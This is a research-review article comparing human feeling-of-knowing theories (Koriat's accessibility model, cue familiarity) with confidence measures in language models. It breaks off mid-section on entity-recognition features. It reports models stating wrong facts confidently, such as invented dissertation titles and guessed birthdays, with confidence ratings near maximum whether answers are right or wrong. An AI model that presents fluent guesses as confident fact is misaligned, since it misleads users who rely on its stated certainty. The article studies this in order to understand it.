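# When model confidence tracks retrieved volume rather than correctness

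## What confidence means for people and for language models

Confidence is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Psychologists study it as part of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Much of their work concerns where the estimate comes from, since people usually can't check the answer when they make it. One influential view, from research on memory, is that people judge by how much comes to mind and how easily, whether or not it is correct. The same question applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers can obtain a confidence figure for nearly any answer these models produce. If this view also holds for models, that figure should be high wherever a lot of material is available, even where the material is wrong.

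In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, a test they describe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Kalai is a computer scientist and the paper's first author, so the question was obscure but had a definite answer. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong (Kalai finished in 2001). None of the models had searched the web.

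A confidence figure of, say, 85% for ChatGPT's answer could have reflected how much related material the question called up, since a model trained on so much text has presumably absorbed a good deal about machine-learning theses. It could also have reflected how familiar the name was, or how consistently the model would have produced the same title. If the figure had carried some information about whether the title was correct, it should have been low.

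Newer models still guess, though some do so much less. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The lowest rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but was not among the models that guessed least. Knowing many facts and declining to guess seem to be separate abilities.

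### Four kinds of confidence score

"Confidence" can refer to several different numbers. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, think this partly explains why studies disagree about whether models can recognise the limits of their knowledge.

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is a rating the model states. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) prompted a model for its best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is correct. The score is the number the model writes, which it produces in the same way as the rest of its text.

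Researchers can also measure confidence from token probabilities, without asking the model how confident it is. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Kim and Kang multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and take the nth root, where n is the number of tokens, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 gets the cube root of 0.36, about 0.71. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probability of the answer's letter.

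For a yes/no answerability judgment, the question comes before any answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, ask the model whether it can answer a question correctly and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies:

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, J is 0.75. In a similar measure called P(True), the model answers first and is then asked whether that answer is true. The measure is the probability the model assigns to "true".

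To measure agreement among samples, researchers ask a model the same question many times with some randomness switched on and count how often the answers match. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples besides the model's main answer and treated two answers as the same if each implied the other. If 12 of the 15 match the main answer, the agreement is 80%. (Semantic entropy, a more elaborate score, measures how widely the answers spread across different meanings.) In a small example of low agreement, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Each reply looks definite on its own, so a reader would need to repeat the question to see that the model was guessing.

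These scores can differ even for the same answer. Kim and Kang took fixed answers from five open models on four question sets and changed only the text that preceded each answer when they measured its token probability. The average was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, although the answers, and therefore their correctness, had not changed.

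### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two different ways. The table below, which uses invented data, lists ten answers, six of them correct, with two confidence scores for each.

| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | yes | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | yes | 60% | 95% |
| 4 | yes | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | yes | 60% | 85% |
| 6 | yes | 60% | 85% |
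| 7 | no | 60% | 85% |
| 8 | no | 60% | 75% |
| 9 | no | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | no | 60% | 75% |

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence (ten bins of equal width is a common choice), take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

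ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

All of Score A's answers fall in one bin, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so its ECE is 0, which is perfect calibration. Score B gives four answers 95% confidence, and all are correct, for a gap of 5 points. Two of its three answers at 85% are correct, for a gap of about 18 points, and all three at 75% are wrong, for a gap of 75 points. Averaging these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, gives Score B an ECE of 0.30, which is poor.

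Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Under score A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Under score B the correct answer scores higher in 22 pairs and ties in 2, so its AUROC is 23/24, or about 0.96.

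So a perfectly calibrated score can be useless for deciding which answers to discard. Score B is badly overconfident, but the four answers it rates above 90% are all correct. It is also easier to fix than score A. Relabelling 95% as 100%, 85% as 67% and 75% as 0% would reduce its calibration error on these ten answers to zero without changing their order. Relabelling cannot make score A rank the answers, because score A does not distinguish between them.

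Real scores fall in between. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. On trivia, they report 0.83 for stated ratings from a version of GPT-4.1 mini that had extra training in giving them. Without such training, stated ratings can look a lot like score A, but with higher values. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum ratings more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

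Large models can still be confident when they are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six laboratories, found that GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 for almost all of its answers, while Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more. In the audit's "buried" condition, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) came with a rating of 80 or above. A provisional regrading, which reclassified some of the wrong answers, lowers that share to about half. The exact share is uncertain, but a substantial number of confident errors remains under every scoring in the audit.

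The choice of measure also affects which kind of score looks best. Steyvers and Peters write that token probabilities tend to follow accuracy from question to question more closely than stated ratings do. Kim and Kang found that this depends on which prompt precedes the answer when the probabilities are measured. Stated ratings had an average AUROC of 0.702, while token probabilities reached 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answers but only 0.568 after the bare question. Using the original prompt seems fairer, since the model never gave those answers to the bare question, but studies differ in which prompt they use and some don't report it.

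### Judgments before and after an answer

The psychological theories concern two easily confused human judgments. A feeling of knowing comes before the answer. For example, someone who cannot recall an actor's name may still be sure of recognising it in a list. The psychologist Asher Koriat's accessibility model attributes this feeling to the amount and intensity of the information that does come to mind. Confidence in the narrower sense is a judgment about a particular answer already given, so people can also consider the answer itself and how hard it was to find.

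Among the model scores, the answerability judgment corresponds to the feeling of knowing. Fu and colleagues call it that, though they mean a function and not an experience. Stated ratings, token probabilities and agreement among samples normally apply to a particular answer, so they are closer to confidence after answering. A theory of one kind of judgment may not hold for the other.

Fu and colleagues also distinguish two errors in the earlier judgment. An illusion is a "yes" to a question the model then gets wrong, and an omission is a "no" to a question it would have got right. On a set of 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had an illusion rate of 68% and an omission rate of 12%. Its judgments erred heavily towards "yes", but they still predicted correctness better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.688.

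### What "retrieved" can mean for a model

To apply a theory about how much comes to mind to a language model, we need a counterpart of "coming to mind". We call this counterpart retrieved volume, meaning the amount of relevant material available when the model's confidence is measured. There are at least three candidates for it.

One kind of retrieval is recall from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model without web access answers trivia questions this way. Earlier research traced factual associations mainly to the middle layers, about a third of the way through the network. Fu and colleagues used a similar method to look for the yes/no judgment. They corrupted the name of the subject inside the network, restored the original activity one layer at a time, and noted which restorations brought the judgment back. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the strongest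 effect came about two-thirds of the way through. That order is consistent with the judgment building on what the model has recalled, but it doesn't show whether the judgment depends on the amount recalled or on something else. Nobody can count the facts that a question activates, so researchers use proxies, such as how widely people have written about the subject.

Another source is text the model has just written. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to mathematics problems, cut each solution off at successive points, and asked at each point whether the model could solve the problem. As the text grew longer, the scores became more decisive, moving towards 1 on problems where the final judgment was "yes" and towards 0 where it was "no". They checked how well the early scores predicted that final judgment, not whether the solutions were right, so it remains open whether the added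 certainty was justified.

Another source is supplied documents, meaning search results, files or passages that someone places in the prompt. Engineers usually mean only this source by "retrieval". It is also the easiest to experiment on, because researchers can add a passage or swap it for a false one without changing the model's weights. A chatbot that searches the web and reasons at length before answering draws on all of these sources at once, so a rise in its confidence does not by itself show which one caused it.

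When a language model recalls something from its weights, "retrieval" is only an analogy. A person can search memory and find nothing, but a model computes probabilities for the next token for any text it is given. "I don't know" is just one possible continuation among all the dates and titles that would fit the sentence equally well. Where a person would remember nothing, a model may therefore produce a fluent guess, perhaps with probability spread thinly over many alternatives.

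Kalai and colleagues warn against making too much of this difference, since people also produce one word at a time. They argue that models err because training fits them to the distribution of language and because most tests reward guessing. But that argument is about where errors come from. For confidence, it still matters that models don't draw a blank as people do, because a person can take the failure to recall anything as a cue, while a model has to get an equivalent cue from somewhere else.

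### Comparisons of people and models

Steyvers and Peters review research on metacognition in people and language models and find both similarities and differences. Both are prone to overconfidence. A model's confidence can be inferred from how much its answers agree, and one theory holds that people judge their own confidence in a similar way, using candidate answers they generate internally. Some evidence also suggests that a model can predict its own behaviour better than it can predict another model's, which a few researchers take as a sign that it has privileged access to its own workings.

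Many psychologists suppose that people form a separate, second-order evaluation of the representations behind a choice. Steyvers and Peters doubt that models do this unless they are prompted or designed to. Models are also worse than people at separating a speaker's belief from their own when interpreting an uncertain statement. Users tend to read longer answers as more confident, even when the model's internal confidence is unchanged, so volume can mislead them.

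Some of the evidence that people and language models are similar in their confidence comes from a study that Trent Cash and Daniel Oppenheimer, two of its authors, discuss in *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview. People and chatbots predicted football games and Oscar winners, answered trivia questions and identified drawings from the game Pictionary. They estimated their total score beforehand and again at the end, and rated their confidence in each answer as they went. The chatbots were about as overconfident as the people and slightly better at giving higher ratings to their correct answers, though both did this rather poorly. Steyvers and Peters urge caution about the comparison of ratings, because AUROC tends to rise with accuracy on the task and the study did not correct for differences in accuracy between people and models.

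The two groups differed in their final estimates. People usually became more realistic after doing the task, which Oppenheimer attributes to having felt how easy or hard it was. The chatbots often did not. As Cash recalls the figures, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 12 of 20 drawings, got one right, and afterwards estimated its score at 16. Oppenheimer concludes that the models lack this feeling of ease. Another possibility is that Gemini had more material to judge by, because the conversation now contained twenty fluent guesses, though hardly any were correct. Results from one model on one task cannot show which explanation is right.

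## The view that confidence reflects how much comes to mind

Asher Koriat's accessibility model explains how wrong material could make a person more confident. Koriat (1993) proposed it in *How Do We Know That We Know?* to explain why people who fail to recall a name can still predict, better than chance, whether they would recognise it. J. T. Hart, whose experiments in the 1960s opened up the subject, thought that people can check directly whether the name is in memory. Koriat argued that they can't, and that they judge by what comes to mind while they search for it.

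### From a search to a feeling of knowing

When a person fails to recall a name, something usually still comes to mind, such as a first letter, the number of syllables, a rough meaning or an occasion on which they heard the name. Words in the question may also prompt associations. Koriat calls all of this partial information. Some of it is correct, and some belongs to a different name.

To separate the correct clues from the wrong ones, the person would need to know the name already. Koriat therefore proposes that the feeling of knowing depends on the total:

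total clues = correct clues + wrong clues

Correct and wrong clues both raise the feeling, but the person's chance of success goes down with more wrong clues. Someone with several correct clues probably has a strong memory of the name and will pick it out of a list, while someone with several wrong ones probably has a weak memory of it or is thinking of another name.

Accessibility also includes the intensity of the clues, meaning how quickly they come to mind, how vivid and specific they are, and whether they keep coming back. Koriat expected correct information to come to mind faster than wrong information. If so, ease of access gives people an indirect hint that the information is correct, even though they have not checked it.

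The person uses the results of the search to predict whether a later attempt will succeed, expecting success if it has produced a lot and another failure if it has produced nothing. Koriat compares this to the availability heuristic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's proposal that people estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Koriat (1994), in *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge*, describes spending a day at a conference trying to remember who had written a certain book on thinking. Koriat had a strong feeling of knowing the name, which seemed to contain a W and an N, and perhaps an S. When a friend suggested Wason, Koriat realised that the letters had come from that name, but that it was not the right one. After putting the letters aside, Koriat remembered that the author was McKellar, a name that contains none of them.

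On Hart's view, the strong feeling came from detecting McKellar all along, whereas on Koriat's, much of it came from clues about Wason. The anecdote fits both accounts, and an experiment to decide between them has to count wrong clues as well as correct ones.

### The letter-string experiment

Earlier experiments had counted only the correct clues. In 1973 M. Blake asked people to memorise three letters and later made them report three, guessing if necessary. People said 32% of the time that they would recognise the string when none of their letters was correct, and 73% of the time when two were. This result doesn't explain how people know what they know, because to rely on the number of correct letters they would first have to know which ones were correct.

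Koriat changed the procedure so that people reported only the letters they thought they remembered. Thirty students at the University of Haifa each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, they named the ink colours of words for 18 seconds as a distraction, then tried to recall the string. They could report any number of letters in any order. Each correct letter earned a point, but one wrong letter cancelled all the points for that string, so students had a reason not to guess.

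Next, the students estimated their chance of recognising the string on a scale from 0 to 100, then tried to pick it out of eight options. They made this estimate on every trial, even after recalling all four letters correctly. Most earlier researchers had skipped trials with correct recall, apparently assuming that people who give the right answer know it is right.

| Letters reported | Mean feeling of knowing | Strings later recognised |
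|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

The feeling of knowing rose with every additional letter. Recognition also rose, though less evenly, from about chance (12.5%) to 90%. Only ten students ever reported no letters, so the top row is the least certain.

Koriat compared trials that had the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the trials with more wrong letters had the higher feeling of knowing. With correct letters held constant, the number of wrong letters correlated 0.76 with feeling of knowing and −0.52 with recognition. With wrong letters held constant, the number of correct letters correlated 0.83 with feeling of knowing and 0.61 with recognition. Koriat calculated all four correlations from group averages, which vary less than single trials, so they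 probably overstate how strong the relationships were on single trials.

On two trials, students got all four letters wrong by reporting the whole previous string, and their feeling of knowing averaged 90. Two trials are weak evidence, but they are a clear example of someone easily retrieving many letters from the wrong string. Partial carry-over was common, with 57% of wrong letters coming from the previous string, compared with 25% expected by chance.

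Even so, the students' judgments predicted recognition fairly well. Koriat measured this with gamma, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Like AUROC, gamma compares every recognised string with every missed one, but it leaves out ties and subtracts the share of pairs ranked wrongly from the share ranked correctly. After Koriat divided each student's judgments into high and low, gamma averaged 0.55, so the recognised string had the higher judgment in about 78% of the untied pairs.

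The judgments worked because 88.8% of the reported letters were correct, so in this experiment counting letters was almost the same as counting correct letters. The number of wrong letters was small and varied little from trial to trial. The total number of letters a student reported correlated 0.83 with the number of correct letters and 0.00 with the number of wrong ones.

Koriat also asked whether the students' judgments contained any information that the count did not. A rule that predicted recognition whenever a student had reported three or more letters was right 72% of the time. The students' own judgments, split at each student's median, were right 61% of the time. The median split may explain part of that gap, because it labels about half the strings as unlikely to be recognised when students recognised most of them. Gamma, a fairer comparison, was 0.58 for the count and 0.51 for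 the judgments among the 27 students who could be compared. Someone who knew only how many letters a student had reported could predict recognition at least as well as the student could.

The feeling of knowing also varied with whether the reported letters were correct. When students reported four letters, it averaged 88.6 if all were correct and 82.0 if some were wrong. Koriat attributes this difference to ease of access, and tested the explanation in a second experiment by timing 24 students as they recalled five-letter strings. When the number of letters was the same, fully correct reports began sooner than partly wrong ones. Reports that began quickly also had a higher feeling of knowing, 43.1 against 38.8 for those that began slowly. People could therefore give higher ratings to correct material without being able to check whether it was correct.

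In this second experiment, wrong letters still raised the feeling, but with correct letters held constant they no longer lowered recognition (correlation −0.03). The feeling rose from 6.1 with no letters to 58.6 with four, then fell to 49.8 with all five. Different students contributed to each average, which may explain the drop.

A third experiment used meaning instead of letters. Twenty-four students learned Hebrew translations of invented "Somali" words. When they could not recall a translation, they could say whether the word meant something good or bad, or abstain. Their feeling of knowing averaged 50.1 when they got this right, 47.3 when they got it wrong and 34.9 when they abstained, so it depended much more on whether they had an impression than on whether that impression was correct. But the feeling barely predicted recognition in this experiment, so the experiment could not help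 explain why such judgments are usually accurate.

### Ordinary and deceptive questions

Letter strings are an artificial test, and nearly everything the students recalled was correct. Koriat also noted that students who had just reported several letters might have felt obliged to give a high rating. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) instead used general-knowledge questions, including some that reliably lead people to the wrong answer.

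In the first experiment, 36 psychology students tried to answer 95 questions, each with a one-word answer. For each question they estimated their chance of picking the correct answer from four options, and they later took a multiple-choice test with those options. Koriat then scored each question on accessibility, the share of students who gave any answer, right or wrong, and on output-bound accuracy, the share of those answers that were correct.

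These scores are different from difficulty. Only 6 of the 36 students answered when asked for Bob Dylan's original family name, but all 6 correctly said Zimmerman. The question was hard, yet its output-bound accuracy was 100%. When asked for the first Roman emperor, 14 students answered and none said Augustus, so output-bound accuracy was 0%. A student with no idea about Dylan's name would probably know it, while a student with the wrong emperor in mind would have less reason to doubt the answer.

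The feeling of knowing averaged 94.8% after a correct answer, 84.2% after a wrong answer and 59.1% after no answer. Students were nearly as sure after a wrong answer as after a correct one. Koriat compared two sets of 37 questions with the same output-bound accuracy, about 54%, but very different accessibility, 25% and 65%. Even students who had given no answer felt more confident about the high-accessibility questions, although they did not do reliably better on them in the test. These students had not written down an answer that they could feel committed to.

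Koriat called a question deceptive if most of the answers it drew were wrong. Of the 95 questions, 37 were deceptive, 52 were ordinary questions that drew mostly correct answers, and 6 were evenly split and left out of both groups. Students' judgments predicted their test results with a gamma of 0.49 across all 95 questions. Gamma was 0.69 for the ordinary questions and −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, for the deceptive ones. When students gave high judgments to deceptive questions, they estimated their chance of success at 94% on average but chose correctly 31% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

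Koriat had expected the relationship on deceptive questions to reverse, not just disappear. An invented example shows why. Someone has to choose between two answers, so guessing gives a 50% chance of being correct. Their confidence starts at 50% and rises by 10 points for every clue, correct or wrong. Their chance of choosing correctly rises by 10 points for each correct clue and falls by 10 for each wrong one.

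| Question | Correct clues | Wrong clues | Confidence | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A | 1 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Ordinary B | 2 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Ordinary C | 4 | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| Deceptive D | 0 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Deceptive E | 0 | 2 | 70% | 30% |
| Deceptive F | 1 | 4 | 100% | 20% |

On the ordinary questions, 7 of the 8 clues are correct, and the person is more confident where they are more likely to succeed. On the deceptive questions, only 1 of the 8 clues is correct, and the person is more confident where they are less likely to succeed. The person follows the same rule in both cases, so their confidence is informative on the ordinary questions only because most of their clues there are correct.

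A mixed test can hide the reversal. Suppose four questions in five are like A, B and C, and the rest are like D, E and F. The average chance of success is then 56% at the lowest confidence level, 62% at the middle level and 68% at the highest. Confidence looks useful overall, even though it is misleading on a fifth of the questions.

Koriat suggested two reasons why the first experiment had not shown a reversal. A few students might have had specific knowledge that made them both confident and correct, such as someone who had lived in Canberra and was asked for the capital of Australia. Also, scores could not fall far below chance with four options to choose from. In the second experiment, 30 students therefore gave a judgment within five seconds, before they could search properly, and later chose between two options. Koriat reused the 37 deceptive questions, along with 37 ordinary ones that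 had drawn about as many answers in the first experiment, and added 36 low-accessibility questions, which hardly anyone tries to answer. The results leave out the 7% of cases in which a student thought of an answer in time.

| Questions | Output-bound accuracy | Mean quick judgment | Correct choices | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.1% | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.31 |
| Deceptive | 18.5% | 76.4% | 43.9% | −0.18 |
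| Low-accessibility | too few answers | 58.7% | 45.1% | 0.02 |

Students were equally confident about ordinary and deceptive questions, although they did far better on the ordinary ones. They did about equally badly on deceptive and low-accessibility questions but were much more confident about the deceptive ones. The reversal Koriat had predicted also appeared, with 24 of the 30 students showing a negative gamma on the deceptive questions. But the reversal was weak (gamma = −0.18), and much of the variation in students' judgments remained unexplained.

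The low-accessibility questions may also have contained less familiar names, which would lower confidence for a different reason. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, later proposed that familiarity and accessibility both matter.

These comparisons assume that a question many people answer will also bring more clues to mind for those who can't answer it. Koriat tested this with another 18 students, who had 30 seconds per question to write down any letters, syllable counts, similar-sounding words or other clues. When they could not find an answer, they wrote down an average of 0.38 clues for ordinary questions, 0.38 for deceptive ones and 0.17 for low-accessibility ones. Their feeling of knowing followed the same pattern, at 67%, 66% and 56%. These counts are small, and Koriat thinks people can't put everything that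 comes to mind into words.

Disagreement among answers did not seem to lower students' quick judgments. Some deceptive questions, such as which state Yale University is in, had drawn as many as nine different wrong answers in the first experiment. Judgments averaged 78.4% for questions that had drawn at least four different wrong answers and 77.5% for those that had drawn three or fewer. This is only indirect evidence about conflict within one person, because the different answers came from different people. Koriat notes that another study, which used a different procedure, found lower feelings of knowing for cues with more associations.

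All these experiments concern predictions of later recognition. A 1976 study by Koriat found a similar pattern in people's confidence in answers they had already chosen. English speakers guessed which English word translated a word from an unrelated language. They were more confident when they chose the translation that most people chose, whether or not it was correct. This makes it more plausible that the theory applies to confidence after answering as well as to the feeling of knowing.

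### Does the quality of the clues matter too?

In *An analysis of the determinants of the feeling of knowing*, Thomas, Bulevich and Dubois (2012) found that a wrong clue does not always raise the feeling of knowing as much as a correct one, although the simplest form of the accessibility model implies that it does. In their first experiment, 46 students saw 60 pairs of words, such as "kiwi" and "lemon" or "plateau" and "lime". The students later saw the first word of each pair and tried to recall the second. If they failed, they could say whether the missing word had been red or blue, and whether it belonged to the same category as the first word. They then rated their chance of recognising the missing word from 1 to 10.

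When students answered only the question about category, their ratings averaged 4.81 if the answer was correct and 4.05 if it was wrong. When they answered only the question about colour, being right made little difference to their ratings. In a second experiment, which used pictures and had 31 students, ratings averaged 4.87 after a correct answer about category and 3.14 after a wrong one, while being right about texture again had no reliable effect. These averages rest on only a few items per student. In all three experiments, how much students retrieved affected their ratings more than whether it was correct.

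One interpretation is that people check clues about meaning against other things they remember and trust the ones that fit. Another is that correct clues come to mind faster. Thomas and colleagues accept that their first experiment cannot distinguish between the two. The second is compatible with the accessibility model, since Koriat had already found that correct letters come to mind faster and that speed raises the feeling of knowing. The evidence on meaning is mixed. Koriat's students were about equally confident whether or not they had judged a "Somali" word's meaning correctly, but an earlier study by Thomas and colleagues found that younger adults gave higher ratings when they were right about whether a word was positive or negative.

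Koriat accepts that people also use the content of what they remember. Someone who can't recall a person's name may remember having introduced that person to a friend, and conclude that they must have known the name. Koriat would call this a "judgment of knowing" instead of a feeling. People can also discount a clue once they see that it is implausible or recognise where it came from, as Koriat did with the letters from Wason. He expects such reasoning to matter more for real-world knowledge than for random letters, and more later in a search.

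This allowance is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If people are more confident about correct clues, its defenders can attribute that to either ease of access or reasoning about content. The theory is easier to refute when people have little time to reason, and the 1995 results support it under those conditions. Students who had five seconds were just as confident about deceptive questions as about ordinary ones.

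### Predictions for language models

Koriat's experiments tested people. For language models, retrieved volume takes the place of the clues that come to mind. Koriat's measure of accessibility does not carry over directly, because it depends on people leaving some questions blank, and many models answer almost everything. Tests on models therefore must use proxies for volume.

If the theory holds for models, confidence should be low where little is retrieved. A model asked about a village that its training data barely mentions may well answer wrongly, but it should give a low confidence score whether or not its answer is right.

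Models should fail worst when they retrieve a lot of material and most of it is wrong. This could happen with a popular misconception, a little-known person who shares a name with a celebrity, or a prompt full of false documents. Adding wrong material should raise confidence about as much as adding correct material. The effect should be clearest in quick scores, such as a yes/no answerability judgment, because a model that reasons at length before giving a rating has more opportunity to detect a contradiction.

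The theory therefore predicts confident errors on obscure questions that have plenty of related material but little about the answer itself, rather than on obscure questions in general. Koriat gives the example that people may feel they know the capital of Sweden because they can recall the capital of Denmark. The question about Adam Kalai's dissertation may be similar. A fair test would compare equally obscure questions that differ in how much related but wrong material surrounds them. The theory predicts that more of this material will raise confidence without improving accuracy.

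Discrimination should also depend on the questions. A gamma of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, so a model's AUROC should be well above 0.5 on ordinary questions and near or below 0.5 on deceptive ones. A model could show this pattern and still have a good average on a mixed test, as the six-question example showed. If confidence also carries information about correctness itself, AUROC should stay above 0.5 even on deceptive questions.

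Koriat's comparison between students' judgments and a simple count of letters suggests another test. Researchers could predict a model's correct answers from its confidence, and then separately from an outside measure of retrieved volume. If confidence predicts them no better than volume does, it may reflect only volume, but if it predicts them clearly better, the model is using something the measure leaves out.

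## The view that confidence reflects how familiar the question is

On Koriat's account, people have to search their memory before they can have a feeling of knowing, because the feeling comes from what the search brings up. In 1987 the psychologist Lynne Reder proposed that the feeling can arise more quickly, from how familiar the words of a question seem. If the words are familiar enough, people feel that they know the answer and start looking for it. Psychologists call this view the cue-familiarity account, the cue being the question that prompts memory. Janet Metcalfe and colleagues applied it to people who had already tried to recall an answer and failed.

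### Familiar words without better recall

Reder tested the idea by priming, or showing people something in advance so that it seems familiar later. As Koriat and Levy-Sadot describe the experiments, participants first judged how common various words were, and some of those words then appeared in general-knowledge questions. Participants were more likely to feel they could answer those questions, but no more likely to recall or recognise the answers.

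In 1992 Reder and Ritter ran a similar experiment with arithmetic. Participants saw a problem and quickly said whether they could retrieve its answer from memory or would have to work it out. After repeated exposure to 25 + 39, they more often said they could retrieve the answers to new problems like 25 + 46 and 25 × 39, apparently because the numbers were familiar.

Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, compared priming the cue with priming the answer in people who learned pairs of words. Rating a cue word for pleasantness beforehand raised participants' feeling of knowing for an answer they could not recall, while generating the answer word instead of reading it generally did not. If people could detect an answer in memory directly, as Hart thought, strengthening the memory of the answer should have had the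 larger effect.

A familiar cue usually also brings more to mind, so none of this rules out Koriat's model. In one of Metcalfe's experiments, priming the cues led people to give more answers, both correct and incorrect. In another study, people who had just seen the names of other cities in a US state felt more sure that they would recognise its capital. The state may have seemed more familiar, or more candidate cities may have come to mind.

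### Varying familiarity and accessibility separately

Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that both accounts are right but apply at different moments. A person reading a question first senses how familiar its subject is. If the subject is very unfamiliar, they say "don't know" and stop. If it is familiar enough, they search their memory, and whatever comes to mind adds to the feeling of knowing. With more time, they may also reason about the content of what came to mind.

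The idea came partly from a question about which state Yale University is in. Of the Israeli students in Koriat's earlier study, 42% gave a wrong answer and none gave the right one. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 45%, when it was 8%. Another group was asked which state the College of William and Mary is in. Nobody answered, and their feeling of knowing was low. The possible answers to both questions are the same 50 states, but students seem to have considered them only for the university they had heard of.

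The researchers wrote questions in sets of four to vary the familiarity of the subject separately from the number of possible answers. One set concerned the choreographer and composer of *Swan Lake* and of a much less familiar ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. People can name far more composers than choreographers, so more possible answers should come to mind for the composer questions. Across the 18 sets, students rated the familiarity of the familiar subjects at 9.0 out of 10 and the unfamiliar ones at 2.8. In 40 seconds, they could list about seven members of the larger categories and two of the smaller ones.

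In the first experiment, 40 students tried to answer, then estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options. In the later experiments, 80 students instead said yes or no when asked if they could pick the right answer from two options, which is much like a model judging whether it can answer a question.

| Judgment | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject | Many possible answers | Few possible answers |
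|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of success | 49.2% | 33.0% | 44.6% | 37.6% |
| "Yes" after 10 seconds | 69.5% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 40.4% |
| "Yes" after about 2.2 seconds | 60.3% | 21.9% | 47.6% | 34.6% |
| "Yes" after about 1.7 seconds | 67.8% | 35.2% | 55.4% | 47.6% |

Both factors raised the feeling of knowing, familiarity more than the other, but neither improved accuracy much. The questions were so hard that students chose correctly 28% of the time from four options and 45% to 47% from two, which is close to guessing. The pattern in the first experiment also held in eight sets of questions that nobody had answered correctly, so the students can't have been detecting answers they had stored.

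As predicted, the number of possible answers mattered more when the subject was familiar, at least when students had time to search. But it also affected the fastest judgments, where it was predicted to have no effect. Koriat and Levy-Sadot suggest that a question calls up some material automatically while a person is still reading it. That may be true, but they added this explanation after seeing the results, and it makes familiarity and accessibility harder to tell apart. They also mention a study of tip-of-the-tongue states in which the amount of information mattered only when the cue was unfamiliar, the opposite of their own result. So there is good evidence that both factors contribute, but weaker evidence that familiarity comes first.

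Familiarity also affects whether people admit ignorance. In earlier experiments that the two researchers review, people were slower to say "don't know" to unanswerable questions that had been made more familiar, and more likely to claim, wrongly, that they knew the answers. Something similar seems to happen in language models.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition inside Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can then see what kind of text activates each feature.

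They first asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between. For each feature, they measured activity at the last token of the name and calculated a score:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

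To find a feature for known names, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. They did the same in reverse for unknown names. Both features were in the middle layers. "LeBron James" activates the known-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter model, and "Wilson Brown", the name of an invented player, activates the unknown-name feature.

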